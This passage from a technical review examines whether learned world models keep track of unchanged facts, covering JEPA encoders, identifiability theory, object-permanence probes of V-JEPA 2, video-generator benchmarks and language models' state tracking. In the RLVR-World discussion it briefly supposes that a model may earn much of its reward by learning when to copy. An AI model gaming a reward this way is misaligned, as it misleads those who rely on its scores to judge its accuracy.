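The average makes the repaired model look better than it is, though. About 70% of it comes from the easiest quarter of the trials, in which the disc only had to reach a coloured zone and the model succeeded 99% of the time. The model succeeded in 16% of the hard pushing trials and in none of the hardest.

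Strohm and colleagues also tested their account of the cause. Doubling the objects' radius made no difference because they still rarely moved. Making them lighter, and the disc larger and faster, raised the changing share of the image to 1.65%, and the original LeWM then succeeded in 53% of trials. But there is no universal threshold, since another version of SLIM reached 1.10% with only 10% success, while PushT needs no help at about 0.6%. The share of the image that responds to actions matters within one task, but an engineer can't use it to predict whether an encoder will keep the burner.

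### Losing what a controller needs

*Preserving Unstable Modes Through Inverse Dynamics in JEPA World Models* (Toso, LeCun and colleagues, 2026) proved that combining prediction with SIGReg allows an even more damaging loss. It studied linear systems, whose behaviour breaks down into modes. In the simplest case, a mode is a quantity that is multiplied by a fixed factor λ at each step when nobody acts. If λ is between −1 and 1, the quantity shrinks towards zero. If λ is greater than 1, the quantity grows until something corrects it.

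A system with one mode of each kind shows how the proof works:

u′ = 1.1u + a

s′ = 0.9s + a

If the encoder keeps s and drops u, the latent dynamics z′ = 0.9z + a are exactly right and the prediction error is zero. If s also has a Gaussian distribution in the data, rescaling it satisfies the regulariser, so the training loss is at its minimum. Yet without corrective action, u grows from 0.01 to about 1.17 in 50 steps, and no rollout of the learned model will show it. Toso and colleagues prove that a controller that sees only the latent state can stabilise a linear system if and only if the encoder keeps every mode that does not decay on its own.

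These modes include the ones with λ = 1, which are the linear counterpart of facts that persist. A burner's setting, for example, stays the same until somebody turns the knob. The setting is easy to predict, but dropping it doesn't increase the prediction error as long as nothing else in the latent state depends on it. The proof relies on the same condition, since s does not depend on u. If the encoder keeps the temperature of the water, the burner's setting becomes useful, because the model can't predict the temperature without it.

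The theorem shows what the objective permits, but an actual training run may turn out better. In CartPole, a simulated cart that has to balance a pole, the researchers computed a controller from a linear approximation of the learned dynamics near the balance point. The controller failed in all ten trials when the model was trained with SIGReg and succeeded in all ten when an inverse-dynamics loss replaced SIGReg. Yet planners that searched through the full nonlinear rollouts succeeded in 90% to 100% of trials even with the SIGReg models. They could hardly have done so if the latent state had lost the information about the pole, so the linear approximation was at fault. Results from a simulated two-legged walker support the inverse-dynamics loss more strongly. The walker covered 9.15 metres with the loss and less than a metre without it, compared with 14.43 metres for a planner that used the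 true simulator.

*Learning Stabilizing Latent Feedback Controllers via Multi-Step Backward Losses* (2026), written at the same time, agrees that forward prediction can lose unstable modes. It objects that the guarantee for inverse dynamics establishes only that a stabilising controller exists, not that it can be computed from the learned model.

Inverse dynamics has a further limit that matters more for persistence. Toso and colleagues prove that if the network recovers the actions perfectly, the encoder keeps every direction of the state that actions can reach within the training horizon. The encoder can still lose the other directions. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, trained a model with this loss on a ball rolling through a maze. The maze contained a block that was in full view of the camera but that the ball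 could not move. They compared 600 pairs of scenes, with the two scenes in each pair differing only in the block's position. The two latent states in a pair were typically about 100,000 times closer together than those of scenes from different pairs, so the encoder had in effect dropped the block.

This result comes from a single training run in one environment, but it is what we would expect from the theory. The remedy favours things the robot can change, such as a burner it can light. The model may still omit a heavy pan that somebody else left on the stove, as it did the block, even though the pan staying put is a clear case of persistence.

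### High reward from an unfaithful model

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider tested whether a model that performs well has kept the right variables. They used their two conditions for a faithful model: the latent dynamics must agree with what the encoder later produces, and different situations must have different latent states.

For the first condition they defined latent rollout consistency (LRC). The model receives a recorded sequence of H actions and predicts the final latent state ẑ_H without seeing new images. The encoder then processes the real observations, and the two results are compared:

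LRC(H) = R²(E(x_H), ẑ_H)

R² is the share of variation in the encoder's output that the prediction explains. A faithful model scores 100% at every horizon. A high score alone is weak evidence that a model is faithful, because a collapsed latent state is also easy to predict, so probes were also used to check whether positions and velocities could be recovered.

DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and LeWM were trained on a pendulum, a cart with a pole and a two-jointed arm, both from images and from the exact physical state. The more consistent model did not always earn the higher reward. In one version of the cart task, where the models received a single image and the true velocities, TD-MPC2 earned a reward of 865 with an LRC of only 5% after 30 steps. LeWM had an LRC of 94% but earned 195, because swinging the pole up takes longer than 30 steps and its planner relies only on the rollouts.

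TD-MPC2 can do well with poor rollouts because it also learns which actions tend to earn reward. When Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider removed the parts that learn this and planned with the latent dynamics alone, the image-based models' rewards fell sharply on the pendulum and the cart. They also examined one TD-MPC2 model trained on 30 tasks from physical states. Across the tasks, the rank correlation between reward and LRC was −0.11 (p = 0.56), which is indistinguishable from zero. Thirty tasks are too few to exclude a weak positive correlation, of up to roughly 0.26, but even a correlation of that size would make reward a poor guide to whether the model is right.

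The probes recovered positions well, with errors 0% to 7% as large as those of a probe trained on shuffled data. Errors for velocities were higher, at 3% to 22%, as expected, because a single image doesn't show velocity. Over longer rollouts, the accuracy of the image-based models approached that of a baseline that repeats the starting state. Supplying the true velocities helped TD-MPC2 and LeWM but didn't close the gap.

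The last experiment ruled out missing information as an explanation. Instead of images, the models received the cart's exact physical state, scrambled by up to three layers of a reversible function that preserved all the information. LeWM solved the task with zero or one layer of scrambling and failed with two or three. The form in which a model receives its variables can therefore determine whether it learns the dynamics.

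### Persistence depends on the coordinates

The form of the variables also settles how much persistence there is to learn. Let p and q be the positions of two cups along a shelf. If the robot moves the first cup by 1, then p changes by 1 and q stays the same. Now rotate the coordinates by 45 degrees:

u = (p + q)/√2

v = (q − p)/√2

The same movement changes u by 0.71 and v by −0.71. Half of the variables persist in the first description and none persist in the second, although each description can be computed exactly from the other. With a hundred objects and a rotation that mixes all the coordinates, moving one object changes a hundred coordinates.

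This is a problem for a verifier that bounds each coordinate separately. Suppose it has established that the robot may move the first cup by up to 1 in either direction and does not touch the second. In the original coordinates, q's range has zero width. In the rotated ones, u and v may each move by up to 0.71. Since q = (u + v)/√2, these two ranges allow q to move by as much as 1. The verifier can no longer prove that the second cup stays still, because that fact is now a relation between u and v, which separate bounds don't capture. A gate that holds single coordinates constant can't preserve the second cup's position either, since u and v both change.

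Nor can data always settle which coordinates are the right ones, as Lachapelle, Rodríguez López and colleagues (2024) show in *Nonparametric Partial Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity*. A small version of their example uses two carts joined by a spring, with a motor on the first:

p′ = 0.9p + 0.1q + a

q′ = 0.1p + 0.9q

with equal and independent Gaussian noise added to each. In the rotated coordinates, the same system is

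u′ = u + 0.71a

v′ = 0.8v − 0.71a

In the first description, the motor acts on one variable and the carts act on each other. In the second, the motor acts on both variables, which don't affect each other. The two descriptions assign the same probability to every sequence of images, so no amount of data can favour either. Here the rotation has created persistence, since with the motor off, and apart from noise, u stays constant while p and q both drift. u is proportional to the midpoint between the carts, a variable that a physicist might well have chosen.

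Rotating the latent coordinates doesn't change LeWM's objective either, as long as the latent dynamics are flexible enough to follow the rotation. Squared error stays the same, and so does a Gaussian with equal spread in every direction. The cups' own positions therefore have no advantage over any rotated mixture of them.

### Fridgeons

The philosopher Jerry Fodor made the general point in 1987, arguing against logicians who justified the inertia assumption by saying that most actions leave most things unchanged. His example, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it, is the "fridgeon". A particle is defined as a fridgeon exactly when Fodor's fridge is running. Switching the fridge on therefore turns every particle in the universe into a fridgeon, which changes an astronomical number of properties at once.

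Logic can handle this easily, because one short rule describes the effect on all the particles. But the example casts doubt on the justification for assuming that most things stay the same. That assumption is true only relative to a list of properties, and Fodor asked what justifies a list that contains colours and positions but not fridgeons. Nelson Goodman had raised the same difficulty about induction. He defined "grue" as true of green things before a certain time and of blue things after it. Every green emerald examined so far has also been grue, so past observations seem to support both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue".

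A learned encoding could contain variables much like fridgeons, which nobody would write into a model of a kitchen by hand. Let b be 1 if the burner is lit and 0 if not, and suppose a latent state of 200 bits consists of b and 199 bits that each record whether a different fact has the same value as b. All 200 facts can still be recovered, but if the robot lights the burner and no other fact changes, every bit flips.

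One way to answer Fodor is to use inertia to choose the variables instead of treating it as a fact that needs justification. Among encodings that fit the data equally well, we prefer the one whose variables change least. Whether this preference picks out the right variables is a mathematical question, known as identifiability.

Klindt and colleagues gave an early answer with SlowVAE, in *Towards Nonlinear Disentanglement in Natural Data with Temporal Sparse Coding* (2020). They assumed that changes from one moment to the next follow a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and long tails, so most variables barely move and a few move a lot. The penalty for a change then grows with its absolute size. Moving one cup by 1 gives a penalty of 1 in the original coordinates and 0.71 + 0.71 = 1.41 in the rotated ones, so the assumption favors the original coordinates. Under a Gaussian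 assumption, the penalty grows with the square of the change and is 1 in both coordinate systems. When the researchers replaced the Laplace assumption with a Gaussian one, the learned variables came out mixed, as their theory predicted.

*Autoencoding Slow Representations for Semi-supervised Data Efficient Regression* (2020) explains that the assumption came from measurements of how objects move in two collections of natural video, which give it some support. Fodor could reply that somebody had already marked out the objects in those videos, so the measurements show that positions change sparsely but not why one should measure positions.

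Lachapelle, Rodríguez López and colleagues (2021), in *Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity Regularization*, used a different kind of sparsity, closer to the logicians' frame axioms. They count how many variables each action or earlier variable influences, rather than how many variables change. Every variable may change at every step, as the temperature of water in a kettle can, as long as few things influence it. In their main example, a scene contains a robot, a tree and a ball. The remote control directly affects only the robot, the robot can knock the ball away, and nothing moves the tree. An encoding that mixes the three positions needs more arrows from cause to effect, so a penalty on arrows tends to exclude it. The penalty also tends to exclude fridgeon-like encodings, because the switch would need an arrow to every variable.

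They prove that, under certain conditions, a model that fits the data perfectly and has no more arrows than the true system must recover the true variables, up to their order and the scale of each. They tested this on artificial data with ten hidden variables, which a random neural network turned into observations. A well-chosen penalty improved the recovery of individual variables. Most competing methods found the right information but left the variables mixed together, as in the rotated coordinates.

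The conditions are demanding:

- The observation at each moment must determine the values of all the variables.
- Variables may influence one another only from one time step to the next, and not within a step. A spoon that moves along with the cup violates this unless the steps are very short.
- The influences must be varied enough. The two carts fail here, because each pulls on the other with the same strength in every state.
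- The pattern of arrows must tell the variables apart. If exactly the same actions affect a cup and its saucer, for example, arrows from actions alone do not separate the two.

The 2024 paper relaxes the last of these assumptions. Lachapelle and colleagues show, for any pattern of arrows, which variables the theory separates and which may remain mixed. But they still assume that the number of variables is known in advance and that the variables are continuous, which excludes on/off variables such as whether a burner is lit.

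This only partly answers Fodor. It replaces an unexplained preference for colours and positions with a stated criterion, and it proves that the criterion sometimes has only one solution. It still assumes that the world contains variables with sparse influences, though engineers can at least test this by checking whether the learned arrows still predict well when the robot tries new actions. The theory also starts from a model that fully accounts for the observations, so it does not guard against an encoder that has already discarded information about the burner. The first condition also fails in any ordinary kitchen, because once the robot shuts the cupboard door, no single image determines where the cups are.

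## What video models keep of objects that go out of sight

When the robot shuts the cupboard door, the cups disappear from the camera image but stay on their shelf. While a cup is in view, a model can get its position from the latest image, so a correct prediction doesn't show that the model retains anything from earlier images. Once the door is closed, a full cupboard looks the same as an empty one, so a prediction that the cups are still there has to draw on earlier images. This makes hidden objects a clean test of persistence. Psychologists have long used them to test infants, who by about five months of age expect a hidden object to go on existing.

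A model can fail the test because its encoder never registered the cup, or because the latent dynamics dropped it after the door closed. A model that generates video can also keep the cup in its latent state but fail to draw it when the door opens. All of these failures look the same in the generated video. A verifier that works with latent states can tolerate bad drawing, but not a cup that the encoder or the dynamics have lost.

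### A probe for hidden objects

Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Tracking Is Not Permanence*, therefore examined latent states directly. Their main subject was V-JEPA 2, a video model from Meta that learns by latent prediction, as LeWM does. In training, part of each clip is hidden, and a network called the predictor estimates what the encoder would have produced for the hidden part. The model comes in three sizes, called ViT-L, ViT-H and ViT-g in ascending order. Xie and Alanwar left its weights frozen and tested it with what they call a belief probe:

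1. They render two videos of a ball rolling across a patterned background. The videos are identical until a certain frame, after which the ball rolls on in one and is gone in the other. From then on they differ only in the strip along which the ball travels.
2. They remove this strip from the encoder's input from that frame onwards. What is left is the same for both videos.
3. The predictor fills in the strip. Call its output ẑ.
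4. The encoder processes both complete videos, which gives two reference values for the strip, z_present and z_absent.
5. They compare ẑ with the two references at the place where the ball should be.

The comparison uses the sum of absolute differences, written ‖·‖₁:

e = (‖ẑ − z_absent‖₁ − ‖ẑ − z_present‖₁) / ‖z_present − z_absent‖₁

If e is positive, the prediction is closer to the video with the ball, and the scene counts as "present". P(present) is the share of 60 scenes that count as present at each 0.27-second step.

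A predictor without any memory would fill the strip with background and score close to 0, not 0.5. To measure this floor, Xie and Alanwar hid the same strip in scenes that never contained a ball. They also calculated the score of a model that just repeats the encoder's output from the last moment the ball was visible, which is the crudest form of the inertia assumption.

| | Moving ball, at once | Moving ball, after 0.27 s | Stationary ball, average from 0.53 s |
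|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L | 0.58 | 0.00 | 0.16 |
| ViT-H | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.41 |
| ViT-g | 0.98 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| ViT-H, no ball ever shown | 0.30 | 0.00 | at most 0.07 |
| Copy of the last view (ViT-H for the moving ball) | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.97–0.98 |

The moving ball is harder to predict because the model has to work out where it has gone. For the stationary ball, the model only has to predict that nothing changes, yet even the best of the three does far worse than copying. Predictions are worse still for a ball inside a visible box. ViT-H's prediction was closer to the video with the ball in 5% of scenes when the box opened after half a second, and in no scenes when it opened after two seconds.

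The encoder does not cause the failure in these scenes. A simple classifier trained on its output detected the ball every time, even when the ball's radius was only four pixels. After a box had closed over the ball, a classifier applied to the encoder's output for the box could still identify whether the ball was inside, with 91% to 100% accuracy over the next 3.5 seconds. This result is less impressive because the encoder processes the whole clip at once, including the frames in which the ball was still visible. But the predictor has access to the same frames. When Xie and Alanwar applied the encoder's own classifier to the predictor's output, it found the ball in the box in 2% of scenes after half a second and in none later.

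"Lost" is a slight exaggeration, since a trace of the ball remains. On a scale where 0 is the video without the ball and 1 is the video with it, ViT-H's prediction for a moving ball was at 0.43 after half a second, compared with 0.14 when there had never been a ball and 0.87 for the copied view. Even so, any method that classifies the prediction by the closer outcome will usually return "absent".

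The result also depends on how much of the surroundings the model is shown. Meta trained V-JEPA 2 with about 90% of the picture hidden, whereas the probe hides only a strip. Xie and Alanwar therefore ran a version closer to the training conditions. They hid a block ahead of the ball in every frame, along with a random 90% of the remaining surroundings. ViT-H now kept the ball until 1.1 seconds after it entered the block, with P(present) at 0.90, while ViT-L and ViT-g still lost it within 0.3 seconds. Xie and Alanwar hypothesize that the predictor fills a gap from its visible surroundings at the same instant when it can, and uses earlier frames only when it must. If they are right, the robot may lose track of cups behind a closed cupboard door, because the rest of the kitchen stays in plain view.

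### What further training installs

A little extra training can add persistence. Xie and Alanwar trained only the predictor, for 3,000 steps, on rendered scenes in which a ball enters a box that later opens. P(present) for a ball in a box rose from at most 0.17 to 1.00 at every delay up to 2.9 seconds, and stayed at or near zero for boxes that had never held a ball. With natural video as the background, P(present) for a ball in a box was between 0.85 and 0.97.

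The predictor learned something cruder than these figures suggest. In another test, a moving ball disappeared into the hidden strip, and the last four frames showed that the strip was empty. For the first 1.6 seconds of the hidden period, the retrained predictor still put the ball in the strip in 65% to 100% of scenes. It had learned a strong default that hidden balls continue to exist, which contrary evidence did not override.

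Training on natural video produced a different kind of excess persistence. Xie and Alanwar hid regions of the video from some moment until the end of the clip, and the predictor learned to keep representing a moving ball for 1.1 seconds after it was hidden. But when they added a third reference video in which the ball stopped where it was last seen, the prediction after 0.8 seconds was closest to that one in 77% of scenes. The predictor had kept the ball's position constant when it should have kept its velocity constant, since the ball was rolling at a constant speed.

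### Why a higher IntPhys score is not permanence

The same 3,000 steps raised ViT-H's score on IntPhys-2019, a benchmark of intuitive physics, from 84.2% to 93.3%. The benchmark pairs videos of possible events with videos of impossible ones, such as an object vanishing behind a screen. A model gets a pair right if its prediction error is higher for the impossible video. The higher score might seem to show that the model had learned object permanence.

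Xie and Alanwar checked this by training on variants of their rendered scenes without the box task. Ordinary moving objects gave an average of 94.3%, slightly more than the box training, although the predictor still lost a ball in a closed box in at least 70% of scenes. Scenes in which nothing moved gave 93.8%, and scenes in which every object jumped to a random position in every frame gave 88.7%. Training on the jumping scenes, where no object persisted, therefore produced nearly half of the gain, presumably because the model became used to rendered images. The ranking of these variants also changed with the scoring rule. On the newer IntPhys 2, the box training brought no improvement, and ViT-H stayed between 51% and 54%, close to chance.

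Prediction error is a doubtful measure of permanence because it rises with anything that is hard to predict. Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026), in *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, tested whether it reflects physical impossibility, using a ball that fell towards either a solid platform or an opening. The ball either stopped at platform height, which is impossible over the opening, or kept falling, which is impossible over the platform. V-JEPA 2's error depended on the ball's path and not on whether the path was possible. Its average error was higher for stopping in both cases, so over the platform the impossible fall got a lower error than the correct stop.

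There is little evidence that the newer V-JEPA 2.1 changes this. *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026) trained classifiers on the internal states of several models, using IntPhys 2. V-JEPA 2.1 scored below V-JEPA 2 with all three kinds of classifier, and with the most flexible one it scored 61% against 78%. All the scores are multiples of 1/51, so the test seems to have had only 51 items, which would make that gap a difference of nine items. The scores also measure what the models encode rather than what they carry forward. Xie and Alanwar tested neither V-JEPA 2.1 nor V-JEPA 2-AC, the version that predicts the effects of a robot's actions and so comes closest to a world model in the sense used here.

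### Predicting pixels or tokens instead

V-JEPA 2 might lose hidden objects because it predicts latent states, so Xie and Alanwar adapted the probe to two models with other objectives. VideoMAE learns to reconstruct masked pixels. Its larger version reconstructed a large hidden ball for 0.3 seconds, but its base versions didn't reconstruct it at all.

NVIDIA's Cosmos-Predict1-4B works more like a language model, converting video into a sequence of discrete tokens and predicting the next ones. Xie and Alanwar compared the probabilities the model gave to the tokens for a box opening with a ball inside and to those for an empty box. They compared the result with a control in which the ball had left the picture just as the box closed. When the box stayed still, the ball's probability relative to the empty box was higher than in the control in 97% of scenes after about one second and in 87% after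 two. When the box moved with the ball inside, the figures were 53% and 23%.

When the control is a box in a scene that never contained a ball, Cosmos appears to retain the ball in the moving box too, in 90% of scenes. However, the other control shows that the model predicted a ball somewhere in the scene, not specifically in that box.

This split between stationary and moving boxes matches the old distinction between inertia and the ramification problem. A ball in a stationary box stays where it is, while a ball in a moving box changes position because something else moved, like the spoon in the cup. The released V-JEPA 2 and Cosmos both fail the moving-box case. Cosmos does better than V-JEPA 2 on the stationary box, so the training objective may matter, but the comparison can't establish that because it has only one model of each kind and the measurements differ. Latent prediction can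 produce persistence. Xie and Alanwar trained ViT-L, both encoder and predictor, for another 16,000 steps with the kind of masks Meta had used, and it then kept a moving ball for 1.1 to 1.6 seconds.

### When the object has to reappear on screen

Video generators have to draw a hidden object again when it comes back into view, and several benchmarks from 2026 test whether they do. One of them, MemoBench (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026, *Memobench*), is built from 196 synthetic and 164 real clips. In each clip, an object is changing when the camera turns away, and the camera later turns back. Each of ten models gets the first frame, a text description and, if it accepts one, a camera path. An image-recognition system then looks for the object in every frame after the camera returns. The Object Reappearance Score is the share of these frames in which the system finds the object, multiplied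 by its average confidence.

The best model, HunyuanWorldPlay, scored 0.58. LTX-Video came third with 0.33 because it hardly moved the camera, so the object never left the picture. The score is also lenient because the recognition system searches for a description such as "cup", and a different cup would satisfy it. LTX-Video's near-static video also gave it the top scores for smoothness, consistency and questions about memory. On the memory questions it scored 57%, and HunyuanWorldPlay scored 56%.

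Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Current World Models Lack a Persistent State Core*, avoided the problem of the motionless camera by scoring separately whether an object goes out of view and returns, and whether it returns in the right state. They generated 9,600 videos with 23 models, but an object left and came back clearly enough to judge in only 2,073 of them. The two abilities were largely unrelated. Gen3C, which stores a three-dimensional record of the scene, brought the object back in 73% of its videos, the most of any model, but its score for the object's state was an unremarkable 0.64 out of 1. Objects typically came back in the state they were in when the camera turned away, so a cat that had been about to jump onto a bed was still on the floor.

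Ma, Liufu and Gkioxari (2026), in *Out of Sight, Out of Mind?*, found the same with processes such as pouring water or a pan heating on a burner. With Google's Veo 3 and OpenAI's Sora 2 Pro, the process continued in 85% of videos when it stayed in view, and in fewer than 20% when something blocked the view or the lights went out. Models with a built-in memory of earlier images froze the scene even more often.

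These generators fail in the opposite way from V-JEPA 2, by leaving unseen objects unchanged when they should change. A generator that freezes a kettle when the robot looks away will never predict that the kettle boils dry. Lu and colleagues also found that models did worst with changes that happen in place, such as folding or tipping over. Gen3C scored 0.71 for objects that had moved and 0.56 for objects that had changed in place, as a burner does.

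Some newer systems are designed to solve this problem. According to *World Observer* (2026), LiveWorld advances the state of things out of view, and HyDRA uses a memory meant to continue their motion. In the test by Lu and colleagues, LiveWorld scored 0.60 and HyDRA 0.45 for the returning object's state, no better than models without such provisions. *iSEE* (2026), an object-centric model trained without labels, addresses whether the slot that held an object before it was hidden still holds it afterwards, which is closer to what a verifier needs to know. The paper describes the examples it illustrates as best cases.

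*World Observer* objects that these benchmarks rely on a vision-language model to judge whether a reappearance looks natural, which can't establish where the object should have been. The objection applies less to MemoBench's reappearance score, which uses no such judge. *Training Object Permanence in World Models* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used human judges. Its benchmark, WROP, has 150 programs that render short animations, 90 about hidden objects and 60 about solid ones. Each animation stops at the key moment, such as when three balls have rolled into a tunnel, and the model has to generate what follows. Zhang and colleagues released 10,000 training examples per program and a 300-question exam.

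They trained a 16-billion-parameter model from NVIDIA's Cosmos 3 family on this material and compared it with 13 others, including some of the strongest commercial systems of 2026. Twenty people saw pairs of answers and chose the better one. The trained model, PWM-WROP, came third with a rating of 1,680, behind Wan 3.0 Prime and MiniMax H3, which tied at 1,724. The next-best model that directly continues a given clip was rated 1,457. That gap corresponds to PWM-WROP winning about 78% of comparisons between the two.

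The other models made errors with hidden objects. In one task, three cups stand on a turntable with a ball under the front cup, and half a turn takes that cup and the ball to the back. Seedance 2.5 rotated the turntable correctly, then lifted the cup now at the front and showed the ball there. It had kept the ball's position constant, when it should have kept the ball under the same cup. Gemini Omni Flash 1.1 showed four balls coming out of the tunnel after only three had entered.

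WROP's ranking is limited evidence that training helps. PWM-WROP's training data came from the same 150 programs that generated the test. Zhang and colleagues didn't include the model they started from in the ranking, and they acknowledge that differences in architecture may explain part of the gap. The ranking is based on 361 comparisons, about 50 per model, in which people also considered natural motion and fit with the text. The ratings measure only which answers people preferred, so even the top model could often lose hidden objects if the others lost them more often.

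When an object is missing from any of these videos, the model may still represent it and only have failed to draw it. Xie and Alanwar point to work by Esmati and colleagues, which found that video generators hold physical information that they do not render. A model can also draw a plausible cup behind an opening door without having kept track of one, because cupboards usually contain cups.

### What rendered scenes can show

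The belief probe compares scenes that look identical but differ in what is hidden. Only rendering can produce such scenes, because two films of a real kitchen with different things in a closed cupboard would never match in every pixel. Rendering also provides the correct answer and makes it easy to add controls, such as the ball that leaves as the box closes. One rendered counterexample is enough to refute the claim that a model always carries hidden objects forward.

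Success in rendered scenes means much less. Xie and Alanwar's belief scores all come from one renderer, in which balls move along a single row at one speed and boxes are rigid. After the training in which every object jumped at random, the predictor still kept a hidden stationary ball in at least 88% of scenes, although it had never seen a ball stay put. On this renderer, the probe therefore can't distinguish learned persistence from familiarity with the images combined with a tendency to copy.

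Testing only on rendered scenes can also lead an engineer to retrain the wrong part of the model. Xie and Alanwar took video of real hands and pasted a coin onto the open palm before the hand closed. Here, unlike in the rendered scenes, the encoder itself lost the object. A classifier detected the coin with 75% to 89% accuracy while the palm was open, but with only 56% to 59%, not much better than guessing, once it had closed. When they trained the predictor alone, it learned to predict a coin in any hand that had held one, even if the coin had been taken away before the hand closed. The model told the cases apart, on a dozen test events, only when they also trained the encoder, with examples of coins taken away. Its score on IntPhys-2019 then fell to about 30%, well below chance.

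## How well language models predict what an action leaves unchanged

A coin in a closed hand is hard for a video model partly because its encoder first has to recognise the coin. A language model can start from a state already described in words, so testing it comes closer to testing the dynamics alone. An engineer describes a kitchen as a list of facts, adds an action such as "light the burner", and asks the model which facts hold afterwards. Some systems ask only for the next observation (what the robot would perceive). The engineer can feed each answer back in as the next state to produce a rollout in words.

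### Missed and invented changes

Suppose the kitchen has three facts and the robot lights the burner. The model can go wrong in two ways:

| | Before | Correct prediction | Missed change | Invented change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burner | off | lit | off | lit |
| Kettle | on the burner | on the burner | on the burner | on the burner |
| Cup | in the cupboard | in the cupboard | in the cupboard | on the counter |

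Either error can make an unsafe plan look safe. The robot seems free to leave the kitchen if the model fails to predict that the burner is lit, or if it later wrongly predicts that the burner goes out.

The usual accuracy figures can be high even when a model misses real changes or invents false ones. The household robot has 1,000 facts to track, and each action changes five of them. A program that copies the old state gets 99.5% of the facts right while missing every change. A model that predicts all five changes and invents five others also scores 99.5%. Even if a model is 99.9% accurate on unchanged facts, 63% of its predicted states contain at least one invented change, assuming the errors are independent.

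### Text games

Wang, Todd and colleagues (2024), in *Can Language Models Serve as Text-Based World Simulators?*, therefore scored the two kinds of transition separately. They tested GPT-4, a 2023 model, on 2,954 transitions from 31 small text games about science and common sense. For each, it received a structured list of all the objects and their properties, an action and, in most versions of the test, the rules of the game.

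GPT-4, when given rules written by a person, predicted the complete next state correctly in 59.9% of the transitions where something changed and 63.5% of those where nothing did. The second figure is more surprising, because copying the input would have scored 100%. In more than a third of the transitions where nothing changed, GPT-4 either altered something that should have stayed the same or copied it incorrectly.

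Wang and colleagues also tried asking the model only for the differences between the old state and the new one. As in Dafny, anything not mentioned was assumed to stay the same. Accuracy rose to 73.9% on unchanged transitions but fell to 51.6% on changed ones. The fall did not occur when a language model had written the rules, so it is less dependable than the rise.

GPT-4 was worst at predicting changes that no action directly causes. In one game, turning on a tap fills a cup standing in the sink. GPT-4 correctly predicted up to 77.1% of direct changes, such as the tap being on, but at most 49.7% of indirect ones, such as the cup filling. When it had to predict both kinds in one step, it more often left out the indirect ones. A model with this weakness would predict that the robot's burner is lit but that the water stays cold.

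Each of these predictions covered a single step from a correct starting state. If accuracy stayed at 59.9% for each step, a model would get every step of a ten-step chain right less than 1% of the time.

A year later, *RLVR-World* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) used the same test for a language model with only 1.5 billion parameters. The model learned first from worked answers and then through reinforcement learning that rewarded accurate predictions.

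| | Nothing changes | Something changes | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model, worked answers only | 38.9% | 24.2% | 32.9% |
| Small model, reinforcement learning added | 83.7% | 33.8% | 63.2% |
| GPT-4 | 73.9% | 51.6% | 64.8% |
| Copying the input | 100% | 0% | about 59% |

The small model scores only slightly lower than GPT-4 in the last column, but it is much better at predicting when nothing changes and much worse at predicting changes. The last row is calculated from the other rows, which imply that nothing changes in about 59% of the test transitions. A program that always predicted no change, with no knowledge of the games, would therefore have scored within six points of GPT-4.

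The gains from reinforcement learning were just as uneven, at 45 points where nothing changes and 10 where something does. Wu and colleagues attribute the remaining errors to the model's small size. The reward may also have contributed, since a model can earn much of it by learning when to copy.

### Objects in boxes

Other tests follow objects through a series of actions. In *Entity Tracking in Language Models*, Kim and Schuster (2023) described the contents of seven boxes, then operations that added, removed or moved objects, and asked models what the boxes contained at the end. Of the models they tested without special training, only those in the GPT-3.5 family could track the contents. They noted that these models had been trained on a lot of code.

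Copying a box's original description inflates the scores here too, because that description is still the right answer if no operation touches the box. *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (2024) therefore breaks accuracy down by the number of operations that affected the box.

Correct answers don't show how a model arrives at them. Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, trained simple classifiers on CodeLlama-13B's internal state after it had read the operations and the start of a question about one box. The classifiers predicted whether an object was in that box with nearly 90% accuracy, but their accuracy stayed below 30% when they predicted which of the seven boxes each mentioned object was in. The model therefore doesn't seem to keep an up-to-date record of all the boxes. Once it has read which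 box the question is about, it retrieves the relevant operations from the text and combines them all at once instead of in order.

A transformer looks back at stored entries to answer a question about the burner. Before anyone asks, there may be no latent state in which a verifier could find the answer.

The shortcut also makes the model predict changes that didn't happen. When an operation removes an object, the model attaches a sort of "removed" tag to the object's name, which suppresses that name in later answers. Because the tag isn't tied to a particular location, taking one cup out of the cupboard can make the model omit an identical cup that is still on the table.

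The original test could never have exposed this, because no two boxes held the same kind of object. Tang and colleagues wrote 300 new examples for each of three situations in which the shortcut should fail, and measured how often the object wrongly disappeared:

- When two boxes held the same kind of object and an operation removed it from one, it also disappeared from the other in 56% of cases with CodeLlama-13B and 27% with the larger Llama-3.1-70B.
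- When an operation removed an object from a box that didn't contain it, the object disappeared from its real box in 84% and 49% of cases. This is weaker evidence, because a reader might also take such an instruction for a slip about the box number.
- When an operation removed an object and a later one put it into another box, it stayed missing in 62% of cases with the smaller model but only 1% with the larger one.

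Erasing the tag inside the network brought the object back in 59% to 74% of the failures of the first two kinds, which is good evidence that the tag causes those failures. The two models date from 2023 and 2024, and they had to answer without writing out intermediate steps. Tang and colleagues think that writing out steps helps because the model has to carry each tag over a shorter stretch of text.

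However, writing out the steps does not remove the errors. *ProRAC* (2025) has a language model extract the initial state and then update it after each action in a series. Its error analysis, which also covers the methods it was compared with, found predictions in which unrelated objects changed and related objects did not, and linked these errors to the frame and ramification problems. The language model also invented preconditions and then declared possible actions impossible, which is a new form of the qualification problem.

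### Frame axioms written from mistakes

If a language model invents changes, one remedy is to tell it what stays the same. WorldEvolver, which Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) present in *Self-Evolving World Models for LLM Agent Planning*, has the model write these statements itself while an agent is at work. None of the model's weights change. The procedure has four steps:

1. The language model predicts the next observation.
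2. The agent acts, and the environment returns the real observation.
3. The language model breaks both texts into short statements with a subject, a relation and an object, such as (fridge 1, is, open).
4. If the two sets of statements differ, the language model looks for facts that the prediction changed and reality did not, and turns them into general rules. The prompt's own example is "Examining an object does not move it."

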